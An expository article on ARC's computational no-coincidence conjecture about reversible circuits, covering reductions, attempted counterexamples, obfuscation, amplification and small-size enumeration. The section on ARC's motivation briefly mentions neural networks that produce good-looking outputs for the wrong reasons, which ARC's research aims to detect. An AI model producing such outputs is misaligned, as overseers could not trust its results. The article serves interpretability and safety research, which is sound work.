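# Automated Provers and Counterexample Search on the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture

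## The conjecture and the machines that might be tried on it

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in theoretical computer science. It states that if a circuit has a certain property so improbable that chance could hardly produce it, then the circuit has a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, formulated the conjecture in 2023, and its researcher Eric Neyman published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Circuits are finite objects that a program can list, search and reason about, and AI systems have recently settled old problems in neighbouring parts of the field, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the conjecture a machine could decide.

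The informal idea behind the conjecture is that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Gowers (2023) calls this the no-coincidence principle and uses it in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* to help explain why mathematicians feel sure of things that nobody has proved. One of his examples is π. Nobody has ruled out that its digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on. Mathematicians do not expect this, because such a bias would need a reason, and almost every reason Gowers can imagine would have shown up within the first million digits.

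### From the principle to a formal statement

Testing the principle requires exact definitions of "coincidence" and "reason". ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits with a single output bit and defined the coincidence as the circuit outputting 1 on every input. But some of the most natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute a constant, so a constant output is not surprising. A checker could also test for the property by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without needing an explanation. ARC eventually settled on reversible circuits and a property that sampling cannot easily detect.

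A reversible circuit is one whose gates are all bijections, meaning that no gate sends two different inputs to the same output. The circuit as a whole then permutes its input strings. ARC's circuits have 3n wires, each carrying one bit. An input is a hit if it ends in n zeros and the circuit's output on it also ends in n zeros. A circuit has property P if it has no hit. The conjecture is that there exists a verifier V, a polynomial-time algorithm (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, accepts or rejects, and meets two conditions:

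- completeness: for every circuit C with P there is some advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- soundness: for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

The advice string plays the part of the reason. ARC suspects that it need be longer than the circuit only by logarithmic factors.

ARC defines a random circuit in a footnote, though it doubts that the details matter much as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well. The circuit has n² layers, each with n gates that have three inputs and three outputs. In each layer, the 3n wires are randomly assigned to the gates, three to each gate. Each gate is chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits.

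How improbable is P? Treat the circuit as a uniformly random permutation of the strings of 3n bits. Fixing the last n bits of the input to zero leaves 2n bits free, so 2^(2n) inputs could be hits, and each of them lands on an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). On average there are 2^n hits. If the inputs behave independently, the chance of no hit at all is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

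The outputs are not quite independent, because a permutation never repeats an output, but this changes the probability only by a constant factor. At n = 10 the probability is already about 10^(−445).

Real circuits have P more often than that. The simplest example negates every bit, so an input ending in n zeros comes out ending in n ones and there is no hit. ARC's distribution yields this circuit when every gate in the first layer flips its three bits and every later gate does nothing, which happens with probability (1/8!)^(n³). For large n, this is far greater than e^(−2^n).

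A rough count suggests that a circuit is very unlikely to have P by chance. At n = 20, a circuit has 8,000 gates, and there are fewer than 2^232,000 ways to choose the gates and wiring. The estimated probability that a random permutation has P is e^(−2^20), or about 2^(−1,513,000). If each circuit were an independent random permutation, the expected number of circuits with P would be below 2^(−1,280,000). So when a circuit of this size does have P, as the negating circuit does, it makes sense to look for a cause in its structure.

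### What the verifier may get wrong

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a fast algorithm can check, and coNP is the class whose no-answers have them. Deciding whether a circuit has P is a coNP problem, because a single hit proves the answer is "no", and anyone can confirm the hit by running the circuit. The problem is also as hard as any in coNP, so a fast verifier that used short certificates to accept every circuit with P and no others would imply NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists don't believe.

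The conjecture is much weaker, because V may wrongly accept rare circuits. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without discernible pattern. Whether there is a hit depends only on the scrambled bits. This leaves 2^n cases, each a hit with probability 2^(−n), so the chance of no hit is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has P. If nothing else distinguishes those circuits from the other 63%, V has to accept those too. The conjecture allows this because random circuits almost never leave a third of their wires untouched. An advice string is therefore more like a plausible argument than a proof, since it identifies structure that could make P true.

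In ARC's original soundness condition, the 99% covers all random circuits, including any that have P, which V must accept. De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, uses a weak version in which the 99% covers only random circuits that lack P. The original implies the weak version, and the two differ substantially only if P is fairly common among random circuits. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, is happy with either. He expects the share of random circuits with P to shrink towards zero, and regards this as a very weak consequence of a standard conjecture that no efficient test can tell deep enough random reversible circuits from random permutations. If the share did not shrink, P would not be an outrageous coincidence and, he thinks, ARC would have to abandon the no-coincidence conjecture.

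### Why ARC wants to know

A trained neural network does something very surprising when it predicts its training data far better than a random network would. ARC hopes to find the structure inside the network that explains this. The explanation need not make sense to a human reader, since it is meant for use in algorithms, for instance to estimate the probability of a rare and catastrophic failure or to notice when a network has produced a good-looking output for the wrong reasons. This work assumes that such explanations exist. ARC writes that a refutation of the conjecture might cause it to lose faith in that assumption and turn to a different line of research.

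Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) lay the groundwork for a neural network version of the conjecture in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, and they see similar stakes. They argue that if the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure behind, and that if it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. Both inferences go far beyond the conjecture itself, because random reversible circuits are, as Dunbar and Aaronson say, a toy model, and gradient descent does not draw networks at random.

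The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has recently spent most of its effort on work other than the conjecture. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) puts a "matching sampling principle" at the centre of the agenda: for any architecture, some method can estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without extrapolating from sampled inputs, and do at least as well as sampling on average over random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) treats the case of multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, and ARC has opened a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms. The no-coincidence principle applies at the next step, to trained networks. When a trained network departs far from what the estimator for random networks predicts, ARC thinks some structure must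 be responsible, and that describing the structure would correct the estimate. This part is much less developed, and Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind.

Paul Christiano, who first raised the question behind the conjecture, returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the plan as two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The conjecture is a formal test of the first bet in one restricted setting. Proving it would leave the second bet open, because a short advice string can exist without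 anyone having a fast way to find it.

### Who believes it

ARC believes the conjecture mainly because of Gowers's intuition, applied to circuits, that if a fact about a circuit is too unlikely to hold by chance, something in the circuit's structure should explain it. Its researchers have also inspected small circuits that have property P and could see why P held. This is mild support at best, because the disagreement is about large circuits.

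Gowers restricts his principle to sufficiently natural statements, whereas the formal conjecture's completeness condition covers every circuit with P, however contrived. ARC substitutes counting for naturalness. Hilton reasons that if ten bits are enough to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, then about ten occurrences among the 2^10 candidates are unsurprising, and only an excess over chance needs a reason. P easily meets that standard, as the count at n = 20 showed. But the count establishes only that chance under a random permutation does not account for the circuits with P. It does not establish that the cause fits into a short string, or that one verifier can recognise every cause, and sceptics question these further claims.

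Neyman has remarked that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, though he based this on conversations with a few professors, not a survey. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, is openly sceptical. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he discusses the version for neural networks and suspects that when a network does satisfy the unlikely condition, the default may be that it does so "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He still likes the question because it has an answer, and either answer would be informative about interpretability. awestover's working notes, *refuting NCP*, state more bluntly that the principle should hold for many "squishy" systems (roughly, the compressible ones) for dull reasons, but should fail in general.

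De Bona, a computer scientist who left an assistant professorship for independent research, also leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. He shows that, under an extra assumption about translations between NP problems, the weak version implies a stronger version in which 99% is replaced by any figure below 100%. The verifier for this stronger version may need computation that grows exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted share of errors. Since a stronger statement is harder to believe, De Bona thinks the result should lower one's confidence in the original, though he leaves open by how much. Hilton was not much persuaded, because he finds the stronger version plausible anyway if the verifier is allowed that much computation, and he does not see why the extra assumption should be true. His reply is fair, since the result is a problem only for someone who accepts the conjecture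 at 99% but doubts it closer to 100%.

No theorem supports any of these positions. De Bona points out that refuting the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field, so a quick refutation is unlikely.

### The machines

Four kinds of machine could be tried on the conjecture. The simplest is enumeration, in which a program goes through all the circuits of some small size and tests each for hits. A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds an assignment that makes it true or proves that there is none. Given a formula describing a single circuit, it would produce a hit or establish P. An SMT solver also handles formulas that involve things like integers and blocks of bits. A proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language with a small trusted kernel, checks every step of a formal proof, whether a person or a program wrote it.

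AI systems that write proofs are the newest of the four, and companies announced two results from them in theoretical computer science in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The conjecture is about 25 years old, and hundreds of studies rely on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. The two computer scientists who proposed it are helping to organise an independent review. In November, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008 and concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than classical ones. The company's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day,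 and the proof has passed Lean's check, as the Czech site Root.cz reported in *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*.

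## What would count as a proof or a refutation

These machines answer different kinds of questions, only some of which bear directly on whether the conjecture is true. With its quantifiers written out, the conjecture is that there is a verifier V such that, for every n, each circuit with P has a short advice string that V accepts, and at most 1% of random circuits have one. The table lists the questions that make up this statement, from easiest to hardest for a machine.

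| Question | Logical form | Tool that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Does circuit C have P? | For every input: no hit | SAT solver |
| Does V miss some circuit of a given size? | There is a circuit with no hit for which V rejects every advice string | Search, with a SAT solver testing each candidate |
| Is V sound at a given n? | Count the circuits for which some advice string makes V accept | Enumeration at very small n, sampling beyond that |
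| Does V work for every n? | For every n: V misses no circuit and is sound | One bad circuit refutes it; only a proof, which Lean can check, confirms it |
| Does any verifier work for every n? | There is a V such that, for every n, V misses no circuit and is sound | A mathematical proof, by a person or an AI system |

### One circuit against one verifier

The questions about V at a fixed size are finite only if V comes with explicit bounds. Suppose V reads at most |C|³ bits of advice, where |C| is the size of the circuit, and always stops within |C|⁴ steps. Then a single circuit refutes V if it has P and V rejects every advice string of at most |C|³ bits. Without explicit bounds, a defender of V can answer that the polynomial limiting the advice length has a higher exponent than the critic assumed, and that a longer advice string works.

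No finite collection of circuits refutes the conjecture itself. Suppose a program finds a million circuits that have P but that V fails to accept. Someone can add the list to V's code so that V accepts them. The amended verifier still runs in polynomial time, and accepting these circuits is correct because they all have P. V can also handle all small cases by brute force. For n up to 20, it can run the circuit on every input that ends in n zeros. There are at most 2^40 such inputs, about a trillion, and because this limit is fixed, the running time is still polynomial in the size of the circuit. Results for n ≤ 20 are therefore only evidence about larger circuits, and the same holds for any other cut-off.

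Taken literally for every n, the original version is false because it fails in the trivial case n = 1. There, ARC's random circuit is a single gate on three wires. It has P when the four inputs ending in 0 all go to the four outputs ending in 1, which happens for 4!·4!/8! = 1/70 of the gates, or about 1.4%. V must accept all of these, so it cannot reject 99% of the circuits. The sensible reading is that soundness must hold for all sufficiently large n, or that it covers only circuits without P, as in the weak version.

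### The reduction from satisfiability

The Alignment Research Center shows in a footnote that deciding P is coNP-hard, that is, as hard as any problem in coNP. Take an ordinary circuit C with n input bits and one output bit. C is satisfiable if some input makes it output 1. Deciding whether a circuit is satisfiable is a standard NP-complete problem, and deciding whether it is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete. Now define a function C' on 3n bits, split into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each:

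- if C(x) = 1, then C'(x, y, z) = (x, y, z);
- if C(x) = 0, then C'(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄), where z̄ is z with every bit negated.

C' is a bijection because it leaves x unchanged, so applying it a second time makes the same choice and undoes any negation. Only inputs that end in n zeros (z = 00…0) affect whether C' has P. For these inputs, the output also ends in n zeros if C(x) = 1, which is a hit, and ends in n ones if C(x) = 0, which is not. So C' has a hit exactly when some x satisfies C, and C' has P exactly when C is unsatisfiable.

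The footnote ends by stating that P(C') is true if and only if C is "satisfiable", which must be a slip for "unsatisfiable". P is in coNP, so a reduction from satisfiability to P would put every problem in NP in coNP as well, proving NP = coNP. With "unsatisfiable", the reduction gives what ARC claims in its main text.

The footnote also leaves out a step. It defines C' as a function, while P is a property of circuits built from small reversible gates. A standard construction, which Canetti, Chamon and colleagues also use in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, fills the gap. It turns any ordinary circuit into a reversible one with proportionally many gates, as long as some spare wires start at zero. The last n wires can serve as the spare wires because they are zero on every input that matters for P. The reversible circuit computes C(x), writes it onto one of these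 wires, restores the others to zero, and then flips the wire that holds the answer. On inputs ending in n zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. If C needs more workspace than n wires, adding unused inputs to C makes n larger without affecting whether C is satisfiable. With enough padding, the result also fits the shape of ARC's random circuits, with gates that do nothing filling the empty places.

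Other questions about reversible circuits are hard in the same way. *Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits* (2026) proves, by a reduction from unsatisfiability, that deciding whether a circuit's auxiliary bits can be returned to their starting values is coNP-complete.

Replacing 99% by 100% therefore makes the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, provided that the 100% refers to random circuits without P. A verifier that meets this requirement accepts exactly the circuits with P, and the reduction then gives short certificates for every other problem in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such certificates exist and V can check them.

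The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not believe NP = coNP, so it needs the verifier's 1% error allowance to matter a great deal. In the discussion of ARC's post, Hilton explains that 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. For example, the share of zeros in a long random string is almost always between 49.9% and 50.1%, but not always. A verifier with a 1% allowance can count the types of gate in a circuit and, if the proportions are odd, immediately accept the circuit as possibly structured. Without the allowance, it would have to determine whether the circuit really has P.

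### Why an explicit family is not a counterexample

Since finitely many circuits cannot refute the conjecture, a critic might look for an infinite family of circuits with P whose shortest advice grows faster than any polynomial. A commenter in the same discussion sketched an argument that nobody can prove such a counterexample. The critic would have to prove that every circuit in the family has P, and that proof would have a fixed length. With small changes, it could serve as advice for each circuit, so the shortest advice would not grow faster than any polynomial.

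Let F be the verifier that reads its advice as a formal proof, from the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), that the given circuit has P. Checking a formal proof takes time polynomial in its length. If ZFC is consistent, F never accepts a circuit that lacks P, because any hit can be proved in ZFC by computing the circuit's output on that input, and a proof that there is no hit would contradict this. F therefore meets the weak version's soundness condition, and the only doubt is whether it accepts every circuit with P.

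Suppose a fast program prints the k-th circuit of the critic's family when given k, and ZFC proves that every circuit in the family has P. Then F accepts advice for the k-th circuit that consists of this general proof, the number k, and a record of the program printing the circuit. The critic cannot avoid this by choosing a different family for each verifier, because F is one of the verifiers the critic has to defeat.

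Neyman replied that the argument rules out only constructive refutations. Somebody might show that every verifier misses some circuit with P without exhibiting one. For a given V, "the first circuit in alphabetical order that has P and that V misses" would then be a valid description, but finding the circuit might take an exhaustive search, in which case the description would not supply short advice.

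This leaves the conjecture open to refutation, but refuting it would be hard. It would require showing that F fails, and therefore that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest ZFC proofs that certain circuits have P. Nobody can yet prove lower bounds of this kind even for much weaker proof systems. In *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits*, Ren, Wang and Zhong (2026) name two obstacles for Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic: there are no techniques for proving that short proofs do not exist, and there are few candidate statements that seem to lack them.

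Gödel's incompleteness theorems suggest another way around the commenter's argument, and a former ARC researcher in the discussion expects them to produce surprising families of circuits that logic cannot handle. We can construct one such family by having the n-th circuit C check whether its input encodes a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then using ARC's reduction to convert C into a reversible circuit. If ZFC is consistent, all these circuits have P, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove the general statement that they do, so the commenter's argument lacks the fixed proof it relies on. The family still does not refute the conjecture, because circuits of this form are easy to recognise and extremely rare among random ones, so a verifier can accept all of them without proof.

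### Circuits planted in disguise

A subtler critic would hide the reason a circuit has P. The critic would start with a circuit that plainly has P, such as the one that negates every bit, and rewrite it many times without changing the function it computes. P depends only on the function, so the final circuit has P too, though it may look random. This is a form of program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling a program while keeping its behaviour.

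Canetti and colleagues propose scrambling reversible circuits by "local mixing", in which each step replaces a small group of connected gates with another group that computes the same function. In an "inflationary" stage, the replacements are larger than the originals, so the circuit grows. For a random circuit with n wires and slightly more than n gates, they suggest about n⁴ such steps, up to logarithmic factors. This stage leaves small clumps of redundant gates that an attacker could find and simplify one by one. A "kneading" stage of about n⁵ steps is meant to spread the redundancy through the whole circuit by replacing larger groups with others of equal size. They give heuristic arguments for the scheme's security but no proof.

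Even if the scrambling were secure, the resulting circuit would not be a counterexample, because the record of the rewriting serves as short advice. The record lists the gates removed and added at each step. V replays these steps from the original circuit, checking that each new group of gates computes the same function as the group it replaces. Each check is quick because the groups touch only a few wires. V then compares the result with the circuit being verified. If the original circuit plainly has P, V never accepts a circuit that lacks it.

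The same idea works for any obfuscator that runs in polynomial time and provably preserves the function. The advice is the original circuit together with the obfuscator's random choices, and V reruns the obfuscator on them. Obfuscation makes the advice hard to find for someone who sees only the final circuit, but the conjecture requires only that the advice exist.

Local mixing gives some reason to doubt ARC's stronger suspicion, that the advice need be longer than the circuit only by logarithmic factors. The scrambled circuit has about n⁴ gates, but the record covers about n⁵ steps, so its length is roughly |C|^(5/4). Nobody has ruled out shorter advice, but scrambled circuits would be a natural place to start for anyone trying to refute the near-linear version and not the polynomial one.

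The circuits that could refute the conjecture are those that have P without anyone having planted it. Canetti and colleagues point out that if a polynomially long chain of local rewritings connected every two circuits of equal size that compute the same function, the chain would be a short certificate of their equivalence, and NP would equal coNP. So, unless NP = coNP, some circuits compute the negation of every bit but have no short chain back to the obvious version, and the rewriting record cannot cover them. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (2023) similarly treats the space of equivalent circuits as broken into disconnected sectors, and assumes that a polynomial number of random moves is enough to mix the circuits inside each one. If so, advice for one circuit in a sector would serve for all of them, with a record of moves attached. Each sector would still need its own reason why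 P holds, and that work leaves open how the number of sectors grows.

Canetti and colleagues base the security of their scheme on a related assumption called split-circuit pseudorandomness. It concerns two ways to get a circuit for a given permutation: drawing one at random from all the long circuits that compute it, or separately drawing two pieces that meet at a random intermediate permutation and together compute it. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the results apart. Nobody knows how to draw such circuits efficiently, so there are no random choices to supply as advice. Canetti and colleagues add that there is no feasible way to verify that a given circuit computes even the identity, and that the assumption might be impossible to test efficiently even if it is false.

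Cryptographers have begun to build on this work. *How to Encrypt with Random Reversible Circuits* (Canetti, Luo and Zhang, 2026) uses the split-circuit assumption to support a new kind of public-key encryption. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that adapts local mixing to quantum circuits, but gives no concrete scheme. The split-circuit assumption and the conjecture could both be true, because the assumption concerns observers who receive no advice, while ARC's verifier does receive advice.

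### What a refutation would prove

Suppose NP = coNP. Then the property P has short certificates, and a verifier that checks them accepts every circuit with P, as the completeness condition requires, and no circuit without it. The weak version of the conjecture is therefore true, so refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP. It would also prove P ≠ NP, as De Bona points out, because the class P, the problems that a fast algorithm can solve, contains the complement of each of its members, and so P = NP would imply NP = coNP.

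The original version also needs property P to be rare, because an exact verifier rejects 99% of all random circuits only if at most 1% have P. Refuting the original version would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP or that P is not rare. Neyman guesses that the share of circuits with P is exponentially small and that a combinatorial argument could prove it, though he has not worked through the details. Such a proof would make the two versions equivalent for large n.

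How rare P is depends on how the circuits are drawn. A commenter pointed out that there are probably distributions under which exactly 1% of circuits have P. The original version would then require V to accept that 1% and nothing else, which would be as hard as proving NP = coNP. ARC replied that it is interested only in natural distributions, such as the one it defined.

NP ≠ coNP would not by itself refute the conjecture. It implies that every verifier that accepts all circuits with P must also accept some without it, which the conjecture allows. A conditional refutation would need a stronger assumption about nondeterministic algorithms, which, like V, may use advice. The best-known candidate is the assumption that demi-bits generators exist. Steven Rudich introduced these in 1997. A generator G stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one. It is a demi-bits generator if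 no efficient nondeterministic algorithm accepts a large fraction of all strings of the longer length while rejecting every string that G can produce. In other words, no sound proof system has, for a large fraction of strings y, a short proof that y is not an output of G.

This assumption has strong consequences for related problems. Ren and colleagues show that if a generator of this kind stretching n bits to 10n exists, then finding a string outside the range of a given circuit is hard even for nondeterministic algorithms. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) shows that a random selection of the generator's output bits forms, with constant probability, a new generator for which short proofs fail on every string, not just on most.

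The assumption also yields circuits that look like counterexamples to ARC's conjecture. Given a random string y of 10n bits, the circuit C checks whether its input is a seed from which G produces y. G has at most 2^n outputs among 2^(10n) strings, so C is unsatisfiable except with probability at most 2^(−9n). When C is unsatisfiable, ARC's reduction turns it into a reversible circuit with P, although nobody deliberately built in a reason for P to hold. If G is a demi-bits generator, no sound proof system has short proofs of P for a large fraction of these circuits.

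Even this does not defeat a verifier that is allowed to make rare mistakes. V can accept every circuit of the form just described, including the few whose y is an output of G. If the critic disguises the circuit by local mixing, the advice is the record of the rewriting, and V accepts if that record leads back to the original form. V remains sound because every circuit it accepts in this way leaves two thirds of its wires unchanged on every input ending in n zeros, which random circuits almost never do. Demi-bits generators limit algorithms that certify that a string did not come from the generator, but ARC's verifier has to recognise structure. When that structure comes from a seed, the seed can serve as the certificate.

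### From 99% towards 100%

A range of statements lies between the conjecture at 99% and NP = coNP at 100%, and the strength of the conjecture depends partly on how quickly they become implausible as the percentage rises. Neyman calls the 99% a lazy choice. He suspects that V could achieve an exponentially small error rate, or any error rate ε if the length of the advice or V's running time may depend on ε, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε.

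De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* reaches an arbitrary ε by improving a verifier in rounds. The initial verifier, V₀, satisfies the weak version. A circuit is an error if it has a hit but V₀ accepts it with some advice. The advice and the hit together form a short certificate of the error, so recognising errors is an NP problem. Because deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, there is a fast translation f such that f(C) has a hit exactly when C is an error.

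De Bona's new verifier V₁ accepts C only if V₀ accepts both C and f(C). If C has P, it is not an error, so f(C) also has P, V₀ accepts both, and V₁ remains complete. If C is an error, then f(C) has a hit, and V₁ wrongly accepts C only if V₀ also wrongly accepts f(C). So V₁ does better than V₀ unless f maps practically every error to another error.

The extra assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity, excludes that case. It states that there is a fixed δ > 0 with the following property. For any NP problem that covers at most 1% of the random circuits with hits, some translation to the hit problem lands outside those circuits with probability at least δ, given that its output has a hit. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ, and after m rounds the rate is at most

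0.01 × (1 − δ)^m.

With δ = 0.1, reducing the error rate to one in a million takes 88 rounds. If a translation takes time |C|^γ, each round multiplies the exponent in V's running time by γ. With γ = 2, the exponent doubles 88 times, growing by a factor of about 3 × 10^26. For a fixed ε, V still runs in polynomial time, which is enough for the theorem.

De Bona finds Reduction-Regularity reasonable but notes that V₀'s errors all share some structure that causes them, and the translation might preserve it. He hopes that translating through satisfiability would remove this structure. ARC's own reduction gives a reason for doubt. It turns every satisfiability problem into a circuit that leaves the x and y wires unchanged. Such circuits are so rare that V₀ can accept all of them while accepting barely more random circuits overall. If it does, it accepts every circuit the translation produces,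 and V₁ is no better than V₀. De Bona needs a translation whose output V₀ often treats like a random circuit, which is a much stronger requirement than the existence of a reduction.

Hilton doubted the assumption itself, while Neyman worried about a stronger result De Bona had mentioned, in which V's running time would grow only linearly with log(1/ε). Because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, one could choose ε small enough to allow less than one error while keeping log(1/ε) polynomial. V would then never be wrong, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman thinks it unlikely that anyone could easily show this. De Bona agreed that the linear bound also requires the optimistic premise that a single polynomial bounds the resources each translation needs, however many rounds there are. Without such a premise, his theorem leaves the conjecture well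 short of NP = coNP.

### What ZFC may be unable to prove

A proof of the conjecture faces a different obstacle, completeness, because it must exclude any circuit that has P by sheer luck and for no reason that V could recognise. Such luck is extremely improbable by the earlier count at n = 20, but a tiny expected number under a model of randomness does not prove that the number is zero. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that no such proof exists, and thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. ARC offers no theorem to support this expectation.

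ARC nevertheless considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that very probably works. Its soundness could still have an ordinary proof, because soundness concerns what typical random circuits are like. If V reads at most ℓ bits of advice, there are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) possible advice strings. If each string makes V accept at most a fraction 2^(−ℓ−8) of random circuits, then all the strings together make V accept less than 2^(−7) of them, or about 0.8%, so V is sound. This argument works only when the advice is shorter than a description of the circuit. For longer advice, the proof would have to show that V accepts only circuits with some rare feature, such as a third of the wires left untouched. Both cases are familiar kinds of combinatorics problems, and a proof assistant could check the solutions.

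If completeness fails for a specific verifier V with explicit bounds, some circuit is a counterexample, and ZFC can prove this by a finite, though possibly enormous, calculation. So if ZFC cannot refute V's completeness, V is complete. A proof that V's completeness is independent of ZFC would therefore show that V is complete, although that proof could not be carried out in ZFC itself. This reasoning does not apply to the full conjecture, which claims only that some verifier exists, because no single circuit can refute that claim.

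The conjecture might also be true for reasons that are uninformative to ARC. The formal statement does not require the advice to describe structure, and ARC acknowledges that a verifier might use advice that has no natural interpretation. A clever test based on sampling could also make the problem trivial, in which case ARC would want to revise the statement. ARC considers an unsatisfying proof more likely than an unsatisfying refutation. One commenter pointed out that if the random circuits contained only standard Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, the all-zero input would always produce an all-zero output. Every circuit would then have a hit, none would have P, and a verifier that rejected everything would trivially satisfy the conjecture. ARC avoids this by drawing its gates from all the bijections on three bits.

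## Enumerating small reversible circuits

The most direct way to test the conjecture is to list every circuit of some small size, pick out those with P, and look for the reason each one has it. A laptop can do this instantly at n = 1. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 576 have P, or 1 in 70, which is too many for the literal 99% condition to hold. All 576 have P because they negate the last bit, whatever they do to the other two. Their four inputs ending in 0 map to the four outputs ending in 1, which leaves only outputs ending in 0 for the other four inputs. A verifier can check this from the gate's table without any advice.

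For larger n, the model of a uniformly random permutation, which gave the estimate e^(−2^n), also has an exact answer. Of the 2^(3n) strings, 2^(2n) end in n zeros. The permutation sends this set to a random set of the same size, and P holds when the two sets have no string in common. The exact probability is therefore

binom(2^(3n) − 2^(2n), 2^(2n)) / binom(2^(3n), 2^(2n)).

The table gives its value for small n, next to the rough estimate and the number of circuits in ARC's distribution.

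| n | Wires | Gates | Circuits | Share with P (uniform permutation) | e^(−2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 40,320 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 × 10^40 | 0.46% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 2 × 10^146 | 1.0 × 10^(−4) | 3.4 × 10^(−4) |
| 4 | 12 | 64 | 6 × 10^361 | 3.8 × 10^(−8) | 1.1 × 10^(−7) |
| 5 | 15 | 125 | 2 × 10^729 | 4.5 × 10^(−15) | 1.3 × 10^(−14) |

The rough estimate is always too high, by a factor that falls towards e ≈ 2.72 as n grows. At n = 2 the exact share is already below 1%. If ARC's circuits behave like uniform permutations at that size, a verifier that tries all 16 relevant inputs meets even the original condition, and n = 1 is probably the only size at which the literal statement fails.

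### Where exhaustion ends

Listing every circuit becomes impossible at n = 2. Each layer splits the six wires into two groups of three, in one of 10 ways, and applies one of 40,320 gates to each group. Four layers give (10 × 40,320²)^4, or about 7 × 10^40 circuits. A machine that tested 10^18 of them a second would need about 2 × 10^15 years.

Tracking sets of strings gets around this obstacle, but only at n = 2. There, whether a circuit has P depends only on the set of outputs it produces from the 16 inputs ending in two zeros. There are about 4.9 × 10^14 ways to choose 16 of the 64 possible outputs, so a program on a very large computer could update the probability of each set layer by layer and compute the exact share of circuits with P. At n = 3, the number of sets exceeds 10^82.

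Restricting the set of gates also makes enumeration easier. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) uses gates that choose whether to flip one bit based on the values of two others. There are 46 such gates on three given wires, which cuts the count at n = 2 to about 2 × 10^17 circuits. A large cluster could test those one by one. A catalogue of the shortest circuit for every permutation would be too large to store at n = 2, where ARC's circuits have six wires. A program can store the 16! ≈ 2 × 10^13 permutations possible on four wires, but five wires already allow about 2.6 × 10^35.

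On four or more wires, circuits of three-bit gates cannot compute every permutation. Every permutation is a series of swaps of two strings, and it is called even or odd according to whether the number of swaps is even or odd. A three-bit gate acts in the same way for every setting of the wires it does not touch, so each swap inside the gate becomes an even number of swaps on the full strings. Every gate is therefore an even permutation, and so is every circuit of such gates. The restricted gates of He and O'Donnell generate all the even permutations, but almost all of these need a number of gates that grows roughly like 2 to the power of the number of wires. ARC's eight gates at n = 2 reach at most about one in 10^48 of them.

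The parity restriction does not change the table. Swapping two inputs that both end in n zeros turns an even permutation into an odd one without affecting P, so exactly half the permutations with P are even.

Random sampling works for slightly larger n than enumeration does. If the model is right, a million random circuits should include about 4,600 with P at n = 2 and about 100 at n = 3. Only one circuit in 26 million would have P at n = 4, and one in 2 × 10^14 at n = 5. For larger n, a program has to construct circuits with P because sampling will never find one.

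### Is P rare among ARC's own circuits?

The table describes uniformly random permutations, but the no-coincidence conjecture concerns random circuits. Hilton expects property P to be rare among random circuits too, because he expects deep random reversible circuits to be pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish them from random permutations. Gowers conjectured that they are pseudorandom, and *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) describes his conjecture as still wide open. A proof would imply that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP.

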